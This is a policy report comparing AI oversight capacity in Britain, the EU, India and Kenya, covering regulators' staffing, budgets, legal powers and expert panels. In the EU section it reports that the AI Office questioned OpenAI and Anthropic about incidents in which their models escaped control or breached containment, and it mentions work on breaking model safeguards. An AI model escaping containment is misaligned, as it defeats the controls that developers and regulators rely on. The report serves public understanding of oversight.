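Perhaps the institute has little that regulators need. It concentrates on security risks, and the cases that Stephenson described to the committee were different. The tax authority had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country, but in 63 per cent of cases they had not left for good. Some had come home across the Irish land border, which the travel data missed. An expert on frontier models would have been no better able to notice this than an official in Northern Ireland.

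In another case, the facial recognition software that Uber Eats used to check its drivers' identities failed to recognise a black driver, so he could not log on to work. He needed money for a court case, and the EHRC provided it. Testers could have measured the software's error rates for different groups, but this takes only ordinary statistics and a good set of photographs. The Home Office had already published such a test of the software police use to search their national database. It found false matches in up to 9.9 per cent of cases for black women.

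The institute's work and Ofcom's overlap more on chatbots. The institute knows how to break through a model's safeguards, and Ofcom has to decide whether companies protect children from harmful replies. Yet the institute's help is not most visible here, which suggests that the difference in subject is not the whole explanation, although some help may be given in private.

Competition for staff is a second possible explanation. The institute's pay and access to unreleased models give engineers at small regulators good reasons to move there, but no published figures show how many have done so. Ofcom built its team in the same job market, which suggests that a regulator with enough money can hire. The EHRC complained that it lacked money and did not mention losing engineers. The institute may have made recruitment harder, but it is a poor explanation for the EHRC's budget, which had already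 been frozen for a decade when the institute opened.

A third explanation is that no statute obliges the institute to help regulators, so a regulator that wants an engineer for six months can only ask. When the institute is busy testing a new model for the prime minister's office, it can easily put off a request from a small regulator. A legal duty to help would change this, provided it came with extra staff and the institute's agreements with developers let it share what it knows.

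Such a duty would still leave a larger gap. If the institute told the three regulators about a dangerous model a month before its release, they could prepare, but they could not keep it off the market. At the February hearing, Shami Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked whether any regulator there could approve or refuse a new AI product before its release. Stephenson said the EHRC could not, and Malcolm said the ICO had no veto. Breeze had already explained that Ofcom's powers apply when companies deploy AI for a particular use.

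Regulators can also lack powers after release. Kendall said in March that the Online Safety Act covered a chatbot if it searched the live web or shared content between users, but not a private conversation between one person and a chatbot. Until Parliament closes this gap, Ofcom could run the test of dieting advice correctly and still have no power to act on the result, which limits the value of training its engineers.

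The difference in subject and the lack of legal powers therefore seem to explain more than competition for staff. They also reinforce each other, because a regulator that can't act on a frontier model has little reason to study one, and the institute has little reason to study benefit fraud. For the smaller regulators, lack of money alone would probably be a sufficient explanation.

### One regulator or many

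In September 2026 the human rights committee called for a single AI regulator. Its report makes 20 formal recommendations, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The committee wants a law that sorts AI systems by risk, requires approval before deploying those that pose a high risk to human rights, and bans some uses, such as guessing people's emotions. The law would also ban developing very powerful systems that could escape human control and do widespread harm. The regulator would set codes of practice, monitor risks and punish companies that break the rules, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

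Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, saying that both can do great good and serious damage and that no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. Breeze replied that AI may need its own regulator if it is more like a drug, but that governments can leave it to the regulator of each sector if it is like electricity, which people use for almost everything.

A single regulator could hire the four or five specialists that 13 regulators can't each employ. It could also regulate the developer of a model that thousands of businesses use, whereas sector regulators mostly deal with those businesses one at a time. The institute would work with one partner that has legal powers, and the two could agree once on how to handle confidential findings.

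The objection to a single AI regulator is that AI in a hospital and AI in a bank have little in common apart from the technology. Someone who decides whether software may read X-rays has to know how radiologists work, including when they are tired, and how many false alarms a ward can tolerate. The medicines regulator has people who know this or can find out quickly. A central AI regulator would have to hire such people or ask the medicines regulator, in which case patients would depend on two bodies agreeing. Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, opposed a single regulator in a June 2026 debate and wanted existing regulators to apply common principles, balanced against their duties on growth, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). Lord Holmes, who had called the debate, wanted a law covering every sector to replace what he called a "piecemeal approach", according to Westminster Brief's *AI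 Regulation Bill*.

The existing regulators were cautious about creating a new one. Stephenson said that the government should first give them enough money to do their work and to cooperate, and then look for gaps. The ICO told the committee that AI's challenges to data protection were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Regulators have an interest in keeping their responsibilities, so their caution is unsurprising. But their point about money is hard to dismiss, because a new regulator would also need a budget, and the government might take it from theirs.

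A new body would also need engineers, and Ofcom employs some of the few in Britain with experience of regulating AI. If the new body hired 30 of Ofcom's 60 specialists, it would halve the strongest AI team among the sector regulators. The government could reduce this risk by initially staffing the new body with secondees who keep their posts at Ofcom, or by paying for more trainees.

As a compromise, Breeze suggested that if Parliament created a coordinating body, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. The central body could then regulate the developers of general-purpose models and keep the shared pool of specialists that the Turing study proposed in 2022, while the medicines regulator continued to oversee X-ray software. Products such as therapy chatbots would still cause arguments because they might be medical devices, online services or both, and somebody would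 have to decide which regulator goes first.

The government normally has two months to reply to a committee's report. That period ended in mid-November, and the government does not appear to have published a reply. In March, Kendall had told the Lords committee that the government preferred to deal with harms case by case.

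## The EU AI Office and the national authorities

The European Union's AI Act requires governments to fund their regulators adequately and lets those regulators call on outside scientists and shared testing facilities. In Britain, by contrast, no law obliges the AI Security Institute to help regulators. The EU Act applies in 27 countries, and Germany can hire far more engineers than Malta. The Act also gives legal powers to a central body, the AI Office, within the European Commission, the EU's executive. By November 2026 the Office had used its powers to question OpenAI and Anthropic, but the Act's promises to national regulators had produced much less.

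### Who supervises what

The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities supervise most of the products that companies build with them. The division in the table follows Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, but the examples are only illustrations.

| What needs supervision | Example | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | The model behind ChatGPT | AI Office |
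| A product from the company that made the underlying model | ChatGPT | AI Office |
| AI built into a very large online platform or search engine | A chatbot inside a big social network | AI Office |
| AI that EU institutions use | A translation tool at the European Parliament | European Data Protection Supervisor |
| Most other AI systems | A bank's lending software | National authorities |

Suppose a company in Malta sells software that ranks job applicants, and the software runs on a model from OpenAI. A Maltese authority supervises the software, while the AI Office supervises the model. If the software ranks women too low, the Maltese staff have to find out whether the fault lies in the model or in the company's instructions to it, and they may need the AI Office's help. If OpenAI sold the same software itself, the AI Office would handle the whole case.

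### Powers over developers

Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, get access to models to evaluate them and require a company to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the Croatian news site tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. It can interview a company's staff during an investigation, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

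The British institute has none of these powers, so when it lost access to new American models in September, it could only wait for ministers to negotiate. The AI Office could fine a company that sold a model in Europe and refused to let the Office test it, but it would probably have little power over a model kept out of Europe.

Within months, the Office used its power to demand information from OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It asked the companies to list every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether the EU was affected and explain what they had changed since.

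These requests demand more of the companies' record-keeping than of the Office's engineers, although writing them required some knowledge of what to ask. The Commission has also mentioned "first enforcement actions" but does not appear to have said whether they included tests of a model.

### Two years to reach the planned size

The Commission planned for the Office to have more than 140 staff when it opened in June 2024, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). An undated article in European Business Review, apparently from early 2025, put the actual staff at about 85 people, only about 30 of whom worked on the AI Act. By autumn 2025 the Office had more than 125 staff, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Its staff passed 140 in 2026, when the Office's powers were about to take effect.

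Most of the AI Office's staff do not enforce the law. Only two of its six units have enforcement as their main job, and together they had 71 staff in July 2026, according to Politis. One deals with regulation and compliance, and the other, the AI safety unit, examines how developers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyber-attacks and loss of control.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Press counts from July were slightly lower, at 37 in tportal and 36 in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). AP reported 38 "additional" people, but it may have mistaken the existing unit for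 new recruits.

If most of the safety unit's 40 staff have technical backgrounds, the unit has at least 21 technical staff. The AI Office as a whole probably has more, since it hired 27 "technology specialists" in 2024, some of whom may work outside the unit. The Commission does not appear to have published a total. By comparison, Britain's institute, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical staff.

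The Commission hopes to add about 40 people to the two enforcement units in 2027, which would bring them to about 111. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, argued for at least 200 in these units. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Office can appoint outside experts to evaluate models, so it may need fewer employees. But its own staff would still have to decide whether an evaluation was good enough to justify an order or a fine.

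### Pay, passports and patience

Recent AI Office job adverts offered between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, according to Transformer. The British institute pays technical staff £65,000 to £145,000, or $88,000 to $196,000 at the exchange rate in the same article. The gap in take-home pay is probably smaller, because EU staff pay little tax. British income tax and national insurance take almost 40 per cent of a £145,000 salary, which leaves about $120,000 before any pension contributions. Neither employer can match the seven-figure packages that leading AI companies offer.

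The rules on whom the Office can hire may therefore explain more of the difference between London and Brussels than pay does. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), the call for the 2027 posts, is open only to EU citizens, so the American who leads the British institute's work on breaking safeguards could not apply. Applicants also need two EU languages and must pass a standard EU recruitment test. Siddhi Pal, who studies the AI workforce at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that the pool of European AI specialists was very small and that many of them preferred London, Paris or the United States to Brussels. The Office also faces political pressure to balance nationalities, although this does not seem to be a formal rule.

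Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, and the head of the Office ran it in the meantime. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in December that the post would go to Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving Commission official. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal. Applications to be the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and that post was still empty a year later. Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, held it by the time enforcement began, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

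The new recruits will start on one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to six years in total, three times as long as the terms of the British institute's senior temporary staff. But an engineer deciding whether to move to Brussels is guaranteed only one year, and an investigation of a large developer could easily last longer.

Friederike Grosse-Holz moved from the British institute to the Office, and at least two people moved the other way in 2025. Those who left the Office gave up a body with legal powers for one without any, so the chance to enforce a law was evidently not enough to keep them. These moves are too few to show a trend, though.

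### A budget that governments dispute

The Commission set up the Office without new money in the EU's 2021–2027 budget plan, according to Euronews (2024). It planned to transfer 20 people from elsewhere in the Commission and recruit 80. Transformer, using figures from the Centre for Future Generations, puts the Office's initial funding at €46.5 million, less than half the £100 million the British institute started with.

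The 40 new posts depend on the EU's budget for 2027 and on its next long-term budget, which covers 2028 to 2034. The Commission has asked for about 2,500 extra staff across all its departments in that period. Lidovky.cz's *Evropská komise by si měla utáhnout opasek* reports that nine governments wrote to oppose the request. They put the cost at €1.4 billion over seven years, or about €80,000 per post each year. At that rate, the 40 posts would cost €3.2 million a year.

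The governments were objecting to the Commission's overall growth, not to AI enforcement, so the Commission could still prioritize the Office within a smaller total. But the nine included Estonia and Latvia, small countries that could gain a lot from a strong central office because they would struggle to build the same expertise themselves.

### The duty to fund national authorities

Article 70 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires each government to give its authorities adequate money, infrastructure and staff, including people who understand AI, data protection and fundamental rights in depth. Governments had to report on these resources to the Commission by August 2025 and must do so every two years after that. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, where the member states are represented, and the Board discusses them and may make recommendations.

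The requirement for "adequate" resources gives a regulator an argument to use with its finance ministry, but it is hard to enforce because the Act sets no minimum number of engineers. The Commission can take a government to the EU's court, but it would have to show that, say, three specialists were too few for that country's market. The national reports on resources could embarrass the countries that spend least, but the Commission does not appear to have published them, so outsiders cannot compare countries.

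Governments also had to name their market surveillance authorities by 2 August 2025, according to Stieffatre's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. More than 15 months later, at an AI Board meeting on 18 November 2026, member states were still presenting their work on appointing them, though some may already have finished. The European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026) does not give the number of countries that had named their authorities or the amount of funding any country had provided. No reliable count of countries that had both named and funded their authorities has turned up for any date in 2026.

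Differences in the authorities' staff and funding are just as poorly documented. Spain set up a dedicated AI supervision agency, AESIA, in 2023, before the Act became law. A dedicated agency can hire specialists for AI alone, whereas a small country is more likely to add the work to an existing regulator's duties. But no current staff and budget figures were found for AESIA or for the authority of a small country that started late, so it is unclear from the public record whether Spain's early start has produced a more capable regulator.

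### Sixty scientists on call

The EU's best-documented attempt to share expertise is a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission appointed them in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Most are academics. They are not allowed to work for an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The panel's job is to advise both the AI Office and national authorities, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

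The scientific panel's membership partly makes up for the limits on the Office's own hiring. At least four-fifths of the experts must come from the EU or from Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, but the rest can come from anywhere. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and ten others from outside those countries. It also lists at least one citizen of every EU country, including one each from Malta and Cyprus.

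The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the rules for the panel and gives strengthening national capacities as the reason for letting authorities ask for help. The Maltese authority in the earlier example would first write a request explaining why it needs an expert and why the help would be proportionate to the problem. The AI Office would then assess the request. If it agreed, the Commission could appoint a lead expert and two others, after checking that they were available and had no conflict of interest.

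A regulator with little expertise may struggle to justify a request for help. The Maltese authority must already suspect that the software treats women unfairly and know roughly what kind of test could confirm it. Absorptive capacity therefore matters before the expert arrives. The Office could help by accepting a rough description of the problem and working out the technical question with the authority.

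A country that calls on the experts may also have to pay fees under Article 69. According to the amended text on ai-act-law.eu, the rate would be the same as the Commission pays them for tasks that the AI Office requests. The earlier version, which DATUREX's *Access to the pool of experts by the Member States* reproduces, left the structure and level of the fees to separate rules. The change makes the fees easier to predict, but free help would benefit the poorest authorities more.

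The experts' time is also limited, because they have other jobs. If each expert gave the panel one day a month, the panel would have 720 days of work a year, equivalent to about three full-time people. Even if the AI Office used none of that time, an equal split would give each of the 27 countries less than 27 days a year.

Most of the panel's work so far seems to have been for the Office. The panel contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, and held a special meeting in October on models that had escaped control. At its November meeting it planned work on evaluations, cyber-attacks, manipulation, dangerous weapons and loss of control. All of this concerns general-purpose models, which national authorities do not supervise. There is no known case of the panel helping a national authority. This may change, since the panel has only existed since June and authorities that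 are still being set up have few cases to bring.

### Shared laboratories and training

Article 84 of the Act provides for shared facilities that test AI systems for national authorities and give them technical advice. This could save small countries a lot of money. Once a laboratory has built a test of recruitment software, it can run the test for Malta, Latvia and Portugal at little extra cost, although it would need job applications in each language. France has its own evaluation centre, but many smaller countries probably do not.

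The Act also requires the Commission to coordinate this testing with the work of the panel's experts. That would be useful because a laboratory can measure how often the software ranks women too low, and an expert can then help the authority interpret the result. No record was found of such a facility testing anything for a national authority.

UNESCO and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure took a more direct approach in 2023, when they launched a project, supported by the Commission, to prepare supervisory authorities for the AI Act. The project was meant to collect examples of how authorities supervise AI, turn them into case studies and train officials. This is a sensible place for a regulator with few engineers to start, because an official who has seen how another country handled a complaint is better prepared to write a request to the panel.

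But we found no published results that show how many officials were trained or what they can now do. The organisers could learn much more from a test than from attendance figures. They could give officials the technical file of an imaginary product before the course and again six months later, and count how many of the planted errors they notice each time.

### The postponed duties

National authorities' hardest work was due to begin in August 2026, when the rules for "high-risk" AI systems would have started to apply. These systems are used for purposes such as hiring or lending, where a mistake can do serious harm. The AI omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for those inside products that other safety laws already cover. The Office's powers over general-purpose models did not change.

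The practical case for the delay is fairly strong. When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it linked the new date to the readiness of technical standards and of the organisations that check products against them. Without standards, national officials would have had to decide alone how much evidence a company needs to show that its recruitment software is fair, and officials in different countries might have decided differently. If hiring is as slow in national authorities as in Brussels, a country that advertises for engineers in January 2027 may have them by the summer, with a few months left to train them before the new date.

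The authorities can practise in the meantime on rules that already apply. The Act has banned some uses of AI since February 2025, and since August 2026 companies have had to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot. Checking whether a chatbot is disclosed is much easier than judging whether a lending system is fair, but it still teaches staff how to open a case, ask a company for evidence and work with lawyers.

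The delay may, however, lead governments to postpone funding, because they tend to pay for work when it falls due. A finance minister who is short of money can now reasonably tell the AI authority to ask again next year. If that happens in 2027 as well, the authority will start hiring only when the duties begin and will be no better off than before the delay. Nobody appears to have measured whether national budgets have been cut or postponed since the omnibus.

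Deadlines were not working particularly well even before the delay, as some countries seem to have taken a long time just to name their authorities. The postponement therefore probably helps countries that have already set money aside and does little for the others. Budgets for 2027 will be a better sign of readiness than statements of intent. On the Act's original timetable, the next reports on resources are due in August 2027, four months before most of the high-risk rules apply. If the Commission published them promptly, it could still press the slowest governments before those rules take effect.

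### What moving cases to Brussels does

The omnibus also confirmed the Office's role in supervising products such as ChatGPT, where one company makes both the model and the product. This is mostly a relief for small authorities, because the 27 member states don't each need a team that can test ChatGPT, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars is less likely to wear down the Commission's lawyers than Malta's. The Office can also demand access to the underlying model, which the product's behaviour often depends on.

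This division of work deprives national staff of the cases from which they could learn most about advanced AI. They still supervise recruitment and lending software, but more and more of it will run on models that only the Office has examined. Over time, they could depend on Brussels for answers they cannot check. A government might also conclude that its own authority doesn't need engineers because the Commission now deals with AI.

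Joint investigations could prevent some of this. The call for the 2027 posts lists them among the tasks of the Office's technology specialists. A Maltese official who spent six months on the team investigating a large chatbot would learn how to question a developer and read a test report, and could use both skills the next time she examined a recruitment product at home. The Commission does not appear to have announced such a joint investigation yet.

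Recruitment by the Office could instead draw expertise away from national authorities. The Office can hire EU citizens, who are also the people national authorities would most naturally employ. In its recruitment call, the Office counts market surveillance experience as an advantage for technology specialists and asks legal officers for experience of investigations or compliance work, which they could have gained at a national authority. Losing a specialist to the Office would be a serious setback for a small authority with only two AI specialists. Her contract would last six years at most, so she might return with more knowledge, but by then one of the companies she investigated could also have offered her a job.

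## India's network of partner institutions

India's government wants outside researchers to do most of the work of its AI safety institute, whereas the EU's scientific panel advises an office with more than 140 staff of its own. India announced the institute in January 2025 as a hub linked to universities, companies and research bodies. By October 2026 the government had chosen 13 research projects but had not formally set up the institute. No public example was found of a regulator using the projects' results.

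### Spokes without a hub

In October 2024 India's electronics and IT ministry asked companies, universities and civil society groups how to design an AI safety institute. Officials told them it could help set standards but would not regulate or issue binding rules, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt mulls setting up Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. Some participants wanted to give it reasonable independence by placing it in an academic institution, such as one of the Indian Institutes of Technology, the country's leading engineering universities.

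The government chose a "hub and spoke" model, described briefly in IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). The IndiaAI Mission, a five-year government programme, would incubate the institute. Partners would join the hub and take up projects under the Mission's safety programme, Safe and Trusted AI. The hub's main job is therefore to assign projects and connect the people working on them.

The Mission chooses partners through open calls on set themes. The first call drew more than 2,000 proposals and produced eight projects, according to Inshorts' *Govt selects 8 responsible AI projects under IndiaAI mission*. The second opened in December 2024 and drew more than 400 proposals from universities, start-ups, research organisations and civil society. The Mission selected five with the help of a committee from several sectors, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025), the government's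 press office. Across both calls, about one proposal in 185 succeeded. Such strict selection should produce good projects, but they reflect what researchers offered to do, which may not be what a regulator most needs.

The Mission had picked the first eight projects by October 2024, three months before the minister announced the institute. The hub has taken much longer to set up, whereas Japan's hosted institute took two months to open. In March 2026 a government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), described the institute as already at work. But the ministry did not advertise for a director until May, and in late July a minister told Parliament that the government was still establishing the institute, according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (Ayush, 2026) reports that on 7 October the Mission's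 chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, still spoke of the institute's formal constitution as a future step.

The project agreements do not appear to be public, so it is unclear who can direct the researchers. Under an ordinary research grant, the university employs them. The funder can withhold the next payment if they don't do the work, but it can't tell them to test a new model instead. If India's partners work on these terms, the hub would have to renegotiate a project or hold another call whenever something urgent came up, and the second call took about ten months.

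The Mission's chief executive is part-time too. The post fell vacant when Abhishek Singh left the ministry. In June 2026 the government gave it to Saurabh Vijay in addition to his job as head of the national identity-number agency, according to Hindustan Times' *India AI Mission gets new CEO*.

### Twenty crore rupees

The safety programme's allocation is ₹20.46 crore over five years (a crore is ten million), according to a ministry reply to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament. This is about $2.5 million, or $500,000 a year, which is a twentieth of the American centre's appropriation. It is 0.2 per cent of the Mission's total of ₹10,371.92 crore, of which ₹4,563 crore is for computing power.

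Divided equally among 13 projects, the allocation comes to:

₹20.46 crore ÷ 13 = ₹1.57 crore, or about $190,000 per project over five years

Indian salaries are low by British standards, so local prices are a better guide to what this money buys. The Mission offers doctoral fellowships worth up to ₹55 lakh (₹5.5 million) each. At that rate, the average project budget could pay for fewer than three doctoral students and nothing else. The actual average is probably lower, because the programme may also have to pay for the hub, and Shrivastava wants more projects once the institute exists.

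The government has also been slow to spend the Mission's money. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) compares the budgets with what happened to them:

| Financial year | Original budget | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | | ₹19.24 crore spent |
| 2025–26 | ₹2,000 crore | ₹800 crore, revised estimate |
| 2026–27 | ₹1,000 crore | |

In its first year, the whole Mission spent less than the safety programme's five-year allocation. If the government spends everything now planned for the next two years, the Mission will have used about ₹1,819 crore by March 2027, or 18 per cent of its total budget.

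No separate figure for safety spending was found. If the programme received its 0.2 per cent share of the ₹1,819 crore, it would have ₹3.6 crore, or about ₹28 lakh per project, which is half the value of a doctoral fellowship. The real figure could well be higher, since small research grants are easier to pay out than large contracts for computing power.

### What the projects have produced

One of the first projects, at IIT Jodhpur, is on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A bank might need this if a customer withdrew permission to use her records. The 13 projects also cover bias, privacy, ways to explain a model's decisions, algorithm auditing, deepfake detection, risk assessment and the security of generative AI, according to Goel's *Govt to support 20 indigenous sovereign AI models under IndiaAI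 Mission*.

Ministers report how many projects the Mission has selected, but we found no completed tool, dataset or test in an Indian language that clearly came from one of them. Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, one of the partner universities, said in October 2026 that India had yet to produce a single AI safety benchmark (a standard test for comparing models). His position gives the complaint some weight, but he may have meant a benchmark that developers use. Rudra Chaudhuri of the Global Innovation Square mentions in a Hindustan Times opinion article, *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, that work on Indian benchmarks is under way.

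The partners may also have published papers that the government doesn't list, and the five newer projects had run for only about a year. The Mission's 62 prototypes and 20 AI products in use came from its much larger programme for developing applications and are not evidence of safety testing.

### The Reserve Bank of India

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), regulates banks and many other lenders. In December 2024 it set up a committee on the responsible use of AI in finance, and it published the results in August 2025, according to the RBI's *Report of the Committee to develop a Framework* (2025). A computer scientist from IIT Bombay led the eight-member committee, which included executives from HDFC Bank and Microsoft India.

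For the committee, the RBI surveyed 612 institutions that hold close to 90 per cent of the sector's assets. Only 127, or about 21 per cent, were using or developing AI (Reserve Bank of India, 2025). None of the smallest urban co-operative banks were. Most of the systems were fairly simple, and customer support and credit decisions were the most common uses.

The table gives the share of those 127 institutions that took each precaution. The numbers of institutions are calculated from the percentages.

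| Precaution | Share | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Checked for bias and fairness, during development only | 35% | 44 |
| Kept a person involved in decisions | 28% | 36 |
| Watched for changes in the data or the model's accuracy | 21% | 27 |
| Kept audit logs | 18% | 23 |
| Used tools that explain a model's decisions | 15% | 19 |
| Carried out regular audits | 14% | 18 |

The institutions were answering their own supervisor, so they had a reason to overstate their controls, and the true figures could be lower. In a second survey, of 76 banks, lenders and technology companies, 67 per cent were exploring generative AI, mostly in experiments such as chatbots for employees.

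The partners' research matches these gaps well, because it covers bias, explanation and auditing, which Indian lenders neglect. Britain's institute, by contrast, works on different problems from many of the country's regulators. An Indian university could help the RBI examine a credit-scoring model without access to unreleased systems from San Francisco companies.

The committee proposed a link of this kind in one of its 26 recommendations, which called for a dedicated institution for finance that would act as a spoke of the national institute, watch for AI risks and set audit benchmarks. It marked this as a short-term task. But the recommendation does not bind the RBI, and a finance spoke would have had no working hub to join in the year after the report appeared.

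So far the clearest influence has run from the regulator to the ministry. The national AI guidelines of November 2025 took their seven guiding principles from the RBI's committee, according to The Federal's *India's AI governance guidelines promise ambitious vision, but uneven road ahead*. People have also carried knowledge between the two. Abhishek Singh sat on the RBI's committee while he was running IndiaAI, although he has since left. Another member, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, now belongs to the expert committee that advises ministers on AI policy, according to Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight*. These links help spread principles, but they don't give bank inspectors a way to test a lending model.

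The RBI would also need its own technical staff to use the institute's help. Six people from its financial technology department did background research, worked on the survey and helped to draft the report. This experience is useful, but it is weak evidence of how many people at the bank could audit a model. The committee recommended training for supervisors and suggested that the RBI set up its own AI institute to provide it.

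This training is more urgent because the committee also wants supervisors to be lenient with a lender after a first AI failure if the lender had taken proper precautions, such as independent audits and red-teaming. A supervisor who can't tell a serious red-teaming exercise from a superficial one would have to take the lender's word that its precautions were proper.

### The case for a network

A network costs little because the universities already have buildings, computers and staff. It can also use people who would never join a government agency, such as a professor who would lose her laboratory and students by moving to Delhi but might give a safety project one day a week. This reduces the risk that an institute will take scarce specialists from the rest of the country. Sahiba (2024), in *India's AI Safety Institute*, argued for a network of universities, companies and civil society partly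 because harm from AI depends on social conditions as well as on technology.

Language may be the best reason to spread the work among partner institutions. India's constitution lists 22 languages, and a central team of 20 engineers could not judge a chatbot's answers in most of them. Suppose the RBI wants to know whether a lender's chatbot misstates repayment terms. The hub writes 200 questions with correct answers, and partners in 11 states translate them into the phrases local borrowers use. Each partner asks every question ten times, which gives 2,000 replies in each language and 22,000 in all.

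If the partner in Chennai finds errors in 4 per cent of a chatbot's Tamil replies and the partner in Kolkata finds errors in 9 per cent of its Bengali replies, the chatbot may be worse in Bengali, or the graders in Kolkata may be stricter. To find out, somebody has to translate a sample from each language and have both teams grade it. The partners can supply the language skills, but a permanent team at the hub would have to write the marking rules, check the graders and keep the test up to date.

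### What the network lacks

India does not yet have a permanent team to maintain the tools its partner institutions build. When a grant ends, the doctoral student who built a tool may leave for a company, and nobody may be responsible for fixing it. Chaudhuri wants an institute with the standing of India's space agency or its Atomic Energy Commission, and warns that powerful models are reaching Indian users untested. An organisation on that scale would compete with the universities for staff, but even ten permanent engineers could remove the worst weakness by maintaining the partners' tools and responding to regulators' requests.

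Access to foreign models is harder to fix. A developer that shares an unreleased model with one government team has to trust that team's security, and the risk would be much larger if 13 projects at different universities and companies could use the model. The hub could test unreleased models itself and leave released ones to the partners, but this would again require permanent staff, and no known agreement gives India's institute access to models before release.

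India has more leverage over models built at home. The Mission is supporting 20 of them, so it could make safety testing a condition of the subsidy. But under the terms described in the RBI's report, it gives start-ups 40 per cent of their computing costs as a grant and takes equity in return for the other 60 per cent. The Mission would therefore own part of the companies whose models its institute was testing. Publishing the test results would make it harder for the Mission to protect those companies.

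The institute has no known duty to help regulators. The national guidelines assign it research, standards and international cooperation, according to The Federal's summary. For now, the financial sector can get some technical help elsewhere. In July 2026 the ministry, two public cybersecurity teams and the security company SISA released a threat report for banks and their regulators, according to Digital India's *Archive Press Releases* (2026). The government has an opportunity to give the institute a duty to help regulators, because in October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation for the following month, according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*.

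### How to tell whether it works

Unlike most regulators, the RBI already has a baseline. Its survey found that 14 per cent of the institutions that use AI carry out regular audits, and it could repeat the survey in 2027 to see whether that share has risen. An increase alone would not show that the institute had helped, because lenders might have improved under pressure from the RBI or their own boards.

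A fairer test would start with 80 lenders that use AI for credit decisions. The RBI could randomly choose 40 to receive a partner university's auditing tool and training first, while the others waited a year. Its inspectors would then examine a sample of models from both groups without knowing which lenders had received the tool. If they found fewer errors that lenders had missed in the first group, the partner's work would have made a difference to lending. The RBI would still lack the capacity it needs if its inspectors could not do the examination without the university's help.

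The best early evidence that the network as a whole is working would be a published test in several Indian languages that a regulator has used in a decision and that someone still maintains two years after the original grant ends.

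## Kenya's attempt to build AI oversight

Kenya was the only African country among the founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Two years later it still has no institute, only a proposal for one in a draft policy. India has not set up its hub either, but researchers are working on projects for it. Kenya's government has a national AI strategy, a technology envoy and several committees, but no AI law and no money set aside for testing AI.

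### What exists at the end of 2026

The information ministry published the draft policy in July 2026. It would create a Kenya AI Safety Institute to test and red-team models, build benchmarks and track incidents, according to Techpoint Africa's *Kenya’s draft AI policy is open for public feedback*. The institute would also assess high-risk systems for bias, security and compliance with ethical standards before they are widely used, according to The Star (2026). In one respect this is a harder job than the British institute's, because British banks can start using a new lending system without waiting for the institute.

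The institute has no budget. The Standard's *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears* reports that in November the ministry admitted to members of parliament that the 2026/27 national budget contains no specific funding for developing or regulating AI. The state spends some money on AI, including a tax authority chatbot and tools that help the health ministry read chest X-rays, but an institute can't use that money to hire staff. Kenya's financial year starts in July, so unless the Treasury finds funds mid-year, the institute's first budget can't begin before July 2027.

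It also has no legal basis. Senator Karen Nyamu sponsored the only AI bill before Parliament, which had its first reading on 2 April 2026, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). The bill would create an AI Commissioner to enforce the law, assess risks, audit systems and monitor them after release, according to The Standard's *Senator Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI*. Unlike in Britain, the same office would both test AI systems and hold legal powers over them.

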